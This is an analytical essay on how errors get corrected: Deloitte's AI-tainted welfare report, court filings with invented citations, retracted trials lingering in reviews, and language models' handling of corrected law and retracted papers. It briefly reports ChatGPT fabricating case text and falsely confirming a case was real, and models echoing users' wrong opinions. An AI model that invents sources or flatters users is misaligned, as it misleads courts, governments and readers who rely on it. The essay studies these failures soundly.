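In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a A$440,000 report for the Australian government on the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte later explained how errors had entered the report. Near the end of the work, its team had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

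On 22 August, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked about four of the report's sources. Deloitte sent a list of corrected references that evening. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which had commissioned the report, included the list in the papers it released.

| Source in the first version | Deloitte's replacement | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
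| Invented book by Lisa Burton Crawford on justice in the welfare state, cited in six footnotes | Real chapter that she co-wrote, "Laws for Machines and Machine-made Laws" | Author, publisher and year |
| Invented book by Crawford on administrative discretion | Real book that she co-edited on executive power | Author and publisher |
| Invented article by Carolyn Adams on responsibility in social security | Real article by Adams on the office of the Australian Information Commissioner | Author only |
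| Article by Terry Carney under a false title | The same article under its real title | Author, journal and issue |

Carney's article is a straightforward fix, at least for the citation. The Crawford chapter could be the source that the AI tool garbled, but the page numbers are hard to explain. The six footnotes cited pages between 45 and 125 of the invented book, a wide range for one chapter, and the replacements give no page numbers.

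The Adams article is the weakest match. It is about how a government office for information rights is organised, while the invented article was about the social security system. Deloitte introduced the Adams article with "Cf", which in legal writing marks a comparison or contrast rather than direct support. It also added a second article on regulation.

The list covered only the sources the journalist had named. When the department checked the footnotes itself, there were at least eight other sources it could not find. Five footnotes gave the wrong number for the same ombudsman's report, but the department caught the mistake in only three and marked the other two as accurate. So part of the problem is that long reference lists are tedious for anyone to check.

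Deloitte also said in its letter of 22 August that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist wrote that the report quoted a judge in a case about an unlawful welfare debt, using words that do not appear in her orders. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26, which do not exist, and misspelt the judge's name.

Deloitte then reviewed the whole report under the direction of its Chief Risk Officer and delivered a new version on 26 September. It had rewritten the reference list and deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to a copy of an Australian Financial Review article in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). The Associated Press (2025) reported that the invented quotation was also gone.

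### Were the new references real?

The available evidence suggests that the replacements were generally real works but some were irrelevant. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, an article in the Australian Financial Review, reported that the revised report contained new citation errors. Two academics questioned the relevance of the citations to their own work and were concerned that Deloitte had replaced invented works with real ones that had little or nothing to do with welfare compliance. Karp did not report that any of the new works were invented.

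A shorter companion document shows more exactly what happened to individual sentences. The June version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) listed academic literature on law, automation and regulation among the evidence its team had reviewed. A footnote gave two examples, a nonexistent book attributed to Crawford and an article by Carney. In September, Deloitte kept the sentence and listed nine works under it. All nine look relevant from their titles, but the sentence describes the evidence the team used to reach its findings, and adding works in September doesn't show that the team had read them by June.

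Another sentence says that Australia pays income support on condition that people look for work. In June its footnote cited a government guide and an article that the department later could not find. The September version kept the guide and replaced the article with two others on this policy, known as mutual obligation. These are sensible sources for the claim, so not all the replacements were irrelevant.

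One citation seems to have become slightly worse in the September revision, even though the revision's main purpose was to correct the citations. In June, a sentence about exemptions from the rules cited the government guide's section on exemptions, and the department had marked that citation as accurate. In September, the footnote said "Ibid", which refers the reader to the previous footnote. That footnote cites the guide's general section on mutual obligation and the two new articles, so the reader is no longer directed to the rules on exemptions.

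The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' website first described the September changes to the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) as "a small number of corrections". According to its page for the review, the department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, which it did not list. The version that Deloitte had reviewed from end to end therefore still contained errors.

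### Finding sources for a finished claim

In both the medical article and the Deloitte report, the writers replaced references but kept the claims those references were supposed to support. In The Guardian's *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* (2025), Chris Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who first noticed Deloitte's errors, said the firm had replaced single invented references with five or more others. This suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source.

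His inference is reasonable but not certain. Deloitte said its team had given the AI tool a full list of sources and some draft citations to complete. If so, the tool may have garbled a real source that the team had for a claim. The Carney article fits that account well. The account explains less easily how the tool could have turned an article about the Information Commissioner into one about social security, or why a team that knew its source would need several works to replace it.

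Looking for a source is also a different task from checking a claim, because someone who needs a reference for a finished sentence can stop at the first paper that agrees with it. Checking the claim means looking at the evidence for and against it, and may lead to changing it.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and 20 papers independently address it. If the claim is true, each paper has a 90% chance of supporting it, and if it is false, each has a 10% chance. A person who picks one paper in advance and finds that it supports the claim can be 90% confident that the claim is true. A person who searches all 20 for a supporting paper will almost certainly find one if the claim is true, but if the claim is false, the chance of finding at least one is still

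1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Finding a supporting paper this way should raise the person's confidence only from 50% to about 53%. A reader who sees only the footnote cannot tell which kind of search produced it.

Asking a language model to do the search probably makes this worse. Citing a study in Nature, Grant notes that models tend to echo their users' opinions, even wrong ones, and considers this a particular danger for lawyers, who have to tell clients whether the law says what they want it to say. When a user gives a model a sentence and asks for a source, the request reveals which answer the user wants.

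In the bus report, the analyst might respond to the objection by citing a news article about a 12% fall in passengers elsewhere or over a different period. The figure would then have a real reference, but the spreadsheet would still show a fall of 2%, and the two routes could still be closed for a bad reason.

### "In no way impact or affect"

The medical article's author and Deloitte both said their corrections did not affect the substance. That can be true, since a false reference does not make a claim false. A writer may also have read the right paper and cited it wrongly.

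Deloitte's assurance is more plausible for some parts of its report than others. Its findings about the computer system drew on technical evaluation, departmental records and interviews, and the invented references barely affect that evidence. Rudge hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because its conclusions agreed with other evidence. But he told the Associated Press that the invented quotation was more serious than the false academic references, because it misstated the law to a government that relied on the report.

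The timing also counts against the assurance. On the day the journalist's questions arrived, Deloitte first wrote that the errors "in no way impact or affect the substantive content", but it did not report finishing its full review until 2 September. That review found further errors, and Deloitte did not change its conclusion. Its final letter, in papers that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released separately, describes the kinds of change it made, but not which claims had lost a source or whether anyone had compared those claims with the new sources.

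Deloitte also gave a weak answer to the one objection about content. The journalist had pointed out that Carney's article seemed to argue against the position Deloitte cited it to support. Deloitte corrected the title and kept the recommendation, calling the conflict "largely academic in nature". It argued that a flexible system could avoid the rigidity Carney criticises. That may be right, but it doesn't show that Carney shares Deloitte's view.

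The medical article depends more heavily on its references. Its author said she had used published literature to support each claim, so a reader needs to know whether the 25 new sources support the same claims. Checking this would require comparing each source with the sentence that cites it, and Retraction Watch did not report that anyone had done so.

### Other courts, and a check by another firm

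The records of these three cases do not show that the same AI model produced both the error and the fix. The record is clearer in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an earlier case in a New York federal court. The airline's lawyers reported that they could not find several decisions the opposing lawyers had cited, and the judge ordered those lawyers to produce copies. They filed what looked like extracts, but ChatGPT had supplied the citations and had also made up the text of several of the decisions. One of the lawyers had also asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes.

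In *Ader v. Ader* (2025), a New York state case, a lawyer accused of filing invented citations defended himself in a brief that contained more of them. As in *Akerlund*, the accusation gave him an obvious reason to look up every citation in his next filing.

The law firm Butler Snow responded differently in 2025, after one of its lawyers put citations invented by ChatGPT into filings in a case about an Alabama prison. Butler Snow had another firm check more than 2,400 citations in its other work. It chose and paid the reviewers, so they were not fully independent, but they had not written the filings and had no mistakes of their own to defend. Deloitte also called its review independent, although a Deloitte executive directed it.

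The outside firm's review is better evidence about finding errors than about fixing them, because the firm was looking for further invented citations, not rewriting the arguments that had relied on the known ones. The review does show that checking many references separately is feasible, at least for a law firm with money and a reputation to protect. The analyst could do something similar on a small scale by asking a colleague to compare every figure in the new draft with the spreadsheet.

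### Why the cases give no failure rate

These corrections attracted attention because they failed. A lawyer who deletes a false citation, apologises and files a clean brief is much less likely to appear in the news. Grant writes that lawyers typically apologise in some form and that repeated misconduct like Sabatini's is rare. There seems to be no count of successful corrections, so the share of flagged references that survive in some form is unknown.

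Researchers could make a rough estimate from court records by collecting filings in which a judge or an opponent had flagged an invented citation, then checking every citation in the same lawyer's next filing. They could also compare lawyers who wrote their own corrections with those who had a colleague do it. Lawyers who ask for help may be more careful to begin with, which would skew the comparison, but it would at least include corrections that worked.

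Carelessness may explain persistent errors as much as the AI tools do. In an October 2025 letter that Australia's parliament published, Deloitte's chief executive apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The same lack of checking that lets an invented reference into a draft can let another into the correction, whichever model wrote it. Grant describes a lawyer willing to sign whatever a machine produced, whereas the human editors who stayed close to an AI draft at least had to read it.

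People may also have reasons to keep a correction small. An author who admits that a claim has no source may have to withdraw it, and a consultant may have to return part of the fee. Deloitte first planned to tell the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". It later told the Department of Finance that it had explained the cause of the errors to its client. The client disputed this, writing that Deloitte had never attributed the errors to generative AI. It asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed. None of this proves that the firm meant to hide anything, but an experiment on language models alone would not capture the pressure to understate an error.

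## Retracted and corrected findings that stay in use

The department that commissioned Deloitte's report could replace the file on its website, but it could not change what readers had already written based on the first version. Scientists have the same problem on a larger scale, but with better records, because journals publish corrections, databases list them, and reference lists show which later papers used a faulty paper. These records show how often a fix reaches the work that depended on the error. In the bus report, the fix likewise has to reach the "sharp decline" and the two routes.

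### Who writes the correction

Journals have two main kinds of official correction. A corrigendum corrects an error and leaves the rest of the paper unchanged, while a retraction withdraws the paper as unreliable. The original authors usually draft a corrigendum, since they have the data and know what they did with it. Journals also expect them to answer their critics. According to BMJ's *Rapid responses*, the medical journal's guide to its online letters, authors have "an academic duty to respond to substantive criticism of their work".

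Journals initiate retractions more often than authors do. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,330 retracted clinical trials for the VITALITY project. Journals initiated 85% of the retractions and the trials' authors 9%. About 71% of the retractions involved problems with the data, and authors who have invented data are unlikely to ask for a retraction.

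Authors often leave criticism unanswered. Of 350 research papers in the BMJ from October 2005 to September 2007, readers criticised 105 on points that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. The authors replied in 47 of these cases (45%). Two editors rated the severity of the criticisms, and the average was the same whether or not the authors replied. Replies to severe criticism were also no better than replies to mild criticism.

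The editors gave these answers an average score of 1.4 and the critics gave them 2.3, apparently on a scale from 1 (fully addressed the criticism) to 3 (did not address it). Public critics of a paper may be hard to satisfy, so a fair score is probably between the two. Replies also are not corrections, and some may have been good defences against mistaken criticism.

In *COMPare*, researchers tried to put pressure on both authors and journals by writing to five leading medical journals about 58 trials whose published results did not match the outcomes specified in advance. The Lancet published 16 of 20 letters, mostly with replies from the trial authors. The BMJ issued a formal correction for one trial but not for another with similar misreporting. According to a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected all the initial letters, and the authors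 who replied elsewhere often made inaccurate statements about how to report outcomes. The researchers were not neutral, since they were assessing replies to their own letters, but comparing planned outcomes with reported ones leaves less room for opinion than most criticism does.

### Emails about retracted trials

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and assesses them by fixed rules. It often includes a meta-analysis, which combines their results into a single estimate. Medical guidelines rely heavily on these reviews, so if a journal retracts one of the studies, someone should check whether the review's conclusion still holds.

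Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, tested whether emails would get authors to address retracted trials in their publications. They started with 27 retracted trials on osteoporosis and neurology, all by one research group, and found 88 reviews and guidelines that had used them as evidence without acknowledging the retractions. Two researchers assessed each publication and expected that removing the trials would change the findings of 45, including 39 substantially.

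Avenell and colleagues assigned each publication at random to one of four groups. They emailed either the contact author alone or up to three authors, with or without copying the editor. In the emails, they listed the retracted trials and asked whether the authors thought they needed to act. If nobody replied, the researchers wrote again a month later, up to three times in all.

Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to about 62%. Copying in the editor made no clear difference (52% versus 48%). Neither change affected what the authors did next. After a year, only nine of the 86 publications had any public response that readers could find: three notices, five letters and one retraction. Only four of the nine were among the 39 publications that most needed correcting. In about half the cases, the original publication had no link to the notice or letter, so its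 readers would still not see the correction.

More outside pressure therefore brought more replies but not more corrections. However, the trial had only nine responses to compare, so it could have missed quite a large effect. Every group also received an email, so there is no way to tell how many of the nine responses would have happened without one. Probably few would have, because nobody who replied mentioned an existing plan to publish a correction.

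The replies partly explain the inaction. For 12 publications, respondents thought the retracted trials made little or no difference, although the researchers had expected a substantial change in three of them. Other authors considered their publication too old or lacked the resources to redo the analysis. In four cases, the contact author already knew about the retractions but had not told readers. Another four contact authors asked what they should do, and the researchers replied that no official guidance existed. For one guideline with more than 1,500 citations, the contact author asked only to be taken off the mailing list.

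These authors had not made the original error. They were like a council officer who has quoted the 12% from the analyst's report in her own paper. Correcting her paper is still her job, but she may feel less responsible for doing it because someone else made the mistake.

### What changes when the trials are removed

Recalculating a result is more reliable than judging whether it would change. Xu and colleagues found 4,095 meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of the 1,330 retracted trials. They first tried to reproduce each published result from the reported data, and succeeded for 3,902 (95.3%). They then removed the retracted trials and recalculated the results.

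A meta-analysis is essentially a weighted average:

pooled effect = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here yᵢ is the effect that trial i measured and wᵢ is its weight, which is larger for more precise trials. Suppose a retracted trial reported a benefit of 30 points, every other trial found a harm of 1 point, and all have equal weight. Pooling the retracted trial with four others gives an average benefit of 5.2 points, and removing it turns the benefit into a harm. Pooling it with 39 others gives an average harm of about 0.2 points, so removing it only makes the harm larger.

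| Effect of removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The pooled effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both changed | 3.9% |
| At least one of the two changed | 20.6% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

These percentages account for the many meta-analyses that share a trial or come from the same review. About four fifths of the meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance. As in the invented example, small meta-analyses were more vulnerable. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with ten studies as with 20 or more.

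Changes in significance are hard to interpret because removing any trial, sound or not, makes an estimate less precise, and that alone will make some results stop being significant. The subgroup results suggest that this happened. Removing trials with data problems changed the significance of 15.7% of meta-analyses, and removing trials retracted for other reasons changed it in 16.0%. Removing sound trials of the same size would show how much of the change comes from bad data.

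In 218 meta-analyses, both the direction and the significance changed. Many of these may have had no studies left to pool. Journals had retracted every study in 205 of the original 4,095 meta-analyses, and Xu and colleagues seem to count such cases as changes in both direction and significance, since one of their examples is such a case.

The 218 meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and 157 clinical guidelines or similar documents used evidence from those reviews, though not all of them necessarily contain a wrong recommendation. For example, a 2006 review compared the anti-nausea drugs droperidol and granisetron using 19 trials, and journals have since retracted 16 of them. The relative risk of nausea was 1.36 with all 19 trials, which was statistically significant, and 0.94 with the remaining three, which could easily be due to chance. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery cites the review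 but does not use this result. The true number of affected guidelines could therefore be lower than 157, but it could also be higher, because the search covered only guidelines in English and missed those that had used a retracted trial directly.

Xu and colleagues also estimate that a retracted trial affects about three reviews on average, but this is true only of the 312 trials that at least one of the reviews had pooled. Across all 1,330 trials, the average is about 0.6.

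The alert trial, whose researchers expected about half of the publications to change, differs partly because of its subject. The research group behind those 27 trials had published several on each topic, and few other trials existed to outweigh them. Avenell and colleagues also cite a study of 50 meta-analyses in which retractions had little influence. The harm a retracted trial does depends mainly on how much other evidence exists.

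### Where the 5% comes from

Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, write that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. The sentence follows a summary of the VITALITY results, so a reader could easily take it to mean 5% of the 847 reviews. It cites the alert trial, but the share with a public response in that trial was nine in 86, or about 10%. The trial's full report does include the 5% figure, but quotes it from another study.

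In *The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews*, Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2022) started with 98 retracted trials and looked for reviews and guidelines that had used them as evidence. Among those published before the retraction, six of 130 reviews (5%) and two of 18 guidelines (11%) had corrected their results. The final journal version covers more publications and reports corrections in nine of 196 reviews and two of 43 guidelines, which is 5% of each.

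The share that corrected themselves without outside help is probably even smaller. Emails from the alert trial had prompted three of the eight corrections in the first version, which leaves five out of 148, or 3.4%. The median correction appeared more than two and a half years after the retraction.

Other authors used trials that journals had already retracted. In the first version of their study, Kataoka and colleagues found 77 such publications that gave readers no warning, and none had issued a correction. They usually appeared more than two years after the retraction, so most of their authors had time to notice it. This failure is common, as 324 of the 847 reviews in VITALITY (38%) appeared after the first retraction of a trial they included.

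The other 95% may still have reached the right conclusion. Kataoka and colleagues did not check whether removing the trials would have changed anything, and the VITALITY results suggest that it often would not. But readers cannot know unless somebody does the calculation and publishes it.

The reference in Mo and colleagues is a small error, because the 5% figure is right for the group of reviews it describes. It is harder to catch than the invented references in the *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article, because the source exists and contains the figure. A reader has to trace the figure one step further to learn what it is a share of.

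A retraction can also cast doubt on an author's other papers. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* covers 9,323 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its careful methods. Of these, 32 pooled at least one study by an author with 24 or more retractions. Another 42 had excluded studies by such authors, but for reasons unrelated to the retractions. Some of the pooled studies may be sound, so re-examining them would be more appropriate than removing them automatically.

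### Citing a paper without mentioning its retraction

Most papers that cite a retracted study mention it as background or compare their own results with it, rather than pooling its data. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, from biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

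They looked for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn" up to five sentences away, read each match, and also counted articles that cited the retraction notice. This search would miss an author who called a study discredited without using those words. Some authors may have finished their article before the retraction, since medical papers can take more than a year to appear. Neither problem seems large enough to change the overall result. Articles cited the papers in about the same places before and after retraction, mainly near the beginning and end, so the retraction had little visible effect on how authors used them.

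Authors acknowledge a retraction more often when it is famous. In 1998, Andrew Wakefield and others published a paper in The Lancet that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Ten of its authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the whole paper in 2010. Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, checked how many later works mentioned the 2004 withdrawal or the 2010 retraction.

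| Year of the citing work | Works that mentioned a retraction |
|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | 123 of 322 (38%) |
| 2011–2018 | 360 of 502 (72%) |
| 2018 alone | 54 of 61 (89%) |

The improvement shows that authors can learn of a retraction and pass it on, but this paper is not typical. Of the 1,153 citing works in the study, 73% cited it to dispute or criticise it, and an author attacking a paper has good reason to mention its retraction. Someone citing an obscure osteoporosis trial to support a claim has no such reason, and may not know the trial was retracted.

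Retracted papers often stay in use even when their retractions are on record. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 in OpenAlex, a public index of research. OpenAlex marked 392 of them as retracted. Other works had cited 212 of the 397 (53%) at least a year after the retraction. Most papers received few of these 2,210 late citations, but one received 637.

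### Corrections missing from training data

Gracia mainly studies the text that language models learn from. A model may learn an error if its training dataset contains the original document but not the correction. Gracia searched four public datasets for corrected errors, using official corrections to European Union law and Internet standards, as well as retracted papers.

The EU publishes a corrigendum as a separate notice and leaves the original publication unchanged, although its website also offers versions with the corrections included. Gracia searched a legal dataset called EurlexResources for wording that the EU had corrected. The search could tell the wrong wording from the right wording for 2,082 corrections, and the dataset still contained the wrong wording for 1,989 of them (95.5%).

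The dataset contains laws as first published and apparently no corrigenda, so a figure near 100% is unsurprising. The figure reflects one decision by the people who built the dataset, not 1,989 separate failures to pass on a correction. Using the corrected versions would therefore remove most of these errors at once.

Many official corrections are trivial, so Gracia also had an AI model classify a random sample of 100. Forty-six of them changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable category, and without it the number falls to 20. In the French version of a directive on drivers' working hours, for example, the original text required employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two.

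Corrected errors were much less common in general web text. Gracia confirmed copies of at least 124 of 1,764 errors in EU law (7.0%), mostly on sites the EU does not run. For Internet standards, the count was 60 of 2,321, but it falls to two with a stricter choice of correction date.

Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly a third of those searched for. In a sample of 145, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. Many of these papers may still contain useful and accurate information, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication.

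### Which version do models give?

Models may not have learned a wrong sentence that appears in a dataset, so Gracia tested five of them with 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and the corrected law. The models, which had no access to documents, were Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B and three from the French company Mistral.

The model gave neither version in more than half of the 295 answers. Of the 127 answers that gave one, 57 (45%) gave the wrong one. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%. The observed 45% is also close to what guessing between two versions would produce. Only one answer in the test included an admission of not knowing.

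Gracia next showed the models both versions and asked which one was correct and in force.

| What the model saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
| The passages and the name of the law | 53.4% |
| The passages, with dates and a label for the corrigendum | 92.9% |

The 53.4% is weaker than it looks. Gracia showed each pair in both orders, and the four larger models chose whichever version came second in 82% to 95% of cases. A model that always chose the second version would score exactly 50%. The four chose the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs, so their choices mostly depended on the order rather than on which text was right.

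With the labels, these four models chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, while the smallest, Mistral 7B, chose it 65% of the time. The labelled test is easy, because the prompt explains that one passage comes from a corrigendum and the label identifies it, but it shows that most of these models could use the information once they had it. If the analyst has to keep the old bus report in the same folder as the new one, marking the old one as superseded should make a model much less likely to take the 12% from it. A label in training data might not work as well, and Gracia did not test that.

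### How reliable are these measurements?

Gracia's study has serious limits, most of which Gracia discloses. One AI model, Claude, read the texts, classified the corrections, wrote the questions and judged the answers. Other sessions of the same model then checked the work. They agreed in 95.8% of cases on whether a correction was serious, but two sessions of one model can misread a text in the same way. Gracia had planned a lawyer's review but used ChatGPT and Gemini instead, and both could see the earlier classifications. A law student checked only the examples and a few other passages.

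Six quality controls failed. The first rule for finding errors in the legal dataset was right in 24 of 30 test cases. Gracia changed the rule after seeing the failures and then got 30 out of 30 on a new sample, but the 95.5% figure depends on the changed rule. Two attempts to measure how often corrected errors circulate on the web also failed, so the result for web text is a minimum count. Gracia published all of these failures and the data so other researchers can check the readings.

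Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measurement tool used in the study. This matters little for the main count, which is easy to verify, but the judgement about which corrections are serious leaves more room for interpretation.

Most importantly, the study does not connect the datasets to the answers. Gracia predicted that a legal language model trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources would prefer the erroneous wording more often than the general model it was built from. The legal model preferred that wording in 53.0% of pairs, and the general model in 54.6%. This difference is the opposite of what Gracia predicted and could easily be due to chance. The wrong answers in the question test may come from other copies of the laws, or from guessing.

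### Can models recognise a retracted paper?

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three downloadable models on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. All the papers had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models, running without internet access, were given each paper's title and abstract and asked whether a journal had retracted it. They answered no or did not identify the retraction for 82% to 88% of the papers.

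The wording of the question may have lowered the scores. The prompt asked the models to answer from the title and abstract, and they often replied, correctly, that the text contained no sign of a retraction. When they identified a retraction, the reasons they gave were usually at least partly wrong. They rarely flagged a sound paper, though, with only 55 false claims in about 49,000 answers based on the full text.

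Asking a second model would have helped only a little. All three missed the same 125 papers, and at least one was right about the other 36 (22%), compared with 29 (18%) for the best model alone. Thelwall also asked the models whether ordinary published articles contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 reported such errors in 97% to 100% of the articles in each journal, so its answers are useless for deciding which papers to distrust.

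An earlier test used ChatGPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Researchers gave it 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns, and asked for reports on their quality. According to *Dead Science Walking* (2026), none of its 6,510 reports (30 per paper) mentioned a retraction or a concern. The result is clear for that model and task, but it is weak evidence about the products of late 2026, which are more capable and can search the web. A search can find a retraction notice that is missing from the training data, provided the model looks for one.

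*Dead Science Walking* also proposes a score for AI systems that write scientific papers:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

Retractions are rare, so a system that cites widely and never checks for them could still score about 0.998 out of 1, and the shortfall would be easy to overlook. A more informative test would be to give systems a set of sources that includes some retracted papers and count how many of those they recognise as retracted.

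### How far the comparison with AI repair goes

In both science and AI-written documents, a correction in one place can leave dependent text elsewhere unchanged. The models in Kruthof's test, for example, updated a number but missed sentences that relied on it. Someone writing a review has a harder job in one respect, because the corrected work is in another publication and nobody may have told them about the correction.

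People and institutions often leave errors uncorrected for reasons that don't apply to a language model. Publishing a correction takes unpaid time and may hurt an author's career, and an organisation that issues medical guidelines may worry about liability if doctors have followed its advice. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a journal's first correction comes a median of 22 months after someone raises a concern. A language model has no reputation to protect and can redraft a document in seconds, so these delays and low correction rates don't indicate how often it will fail to fix a flagged error.

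Task difficulty also explains less in science than in the experiments on models. In *Feedback Friction*, many of the surviving errors were on questions that the model could rarely answer without help. But Xu and colleagues, who had written none of the reviews, reproduced 95% of the meta-analyses and recalculated them without the retracted trials, using data that trained student volunteers had extracted. Rewriting a review's conclusions takes more judgement, but the calculation was clearly possible for most of these reviews. The obstacles were more likely a lack of knowledge, time or motivation.

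None of these studies shows that the original authors are worse at making corrections than others would be. A fair test would randomly assign affected reviews to their authors or to an independent team and count how many corrections reached readers within a year. VITALITY's recalculated results would give both groups the same starting point.
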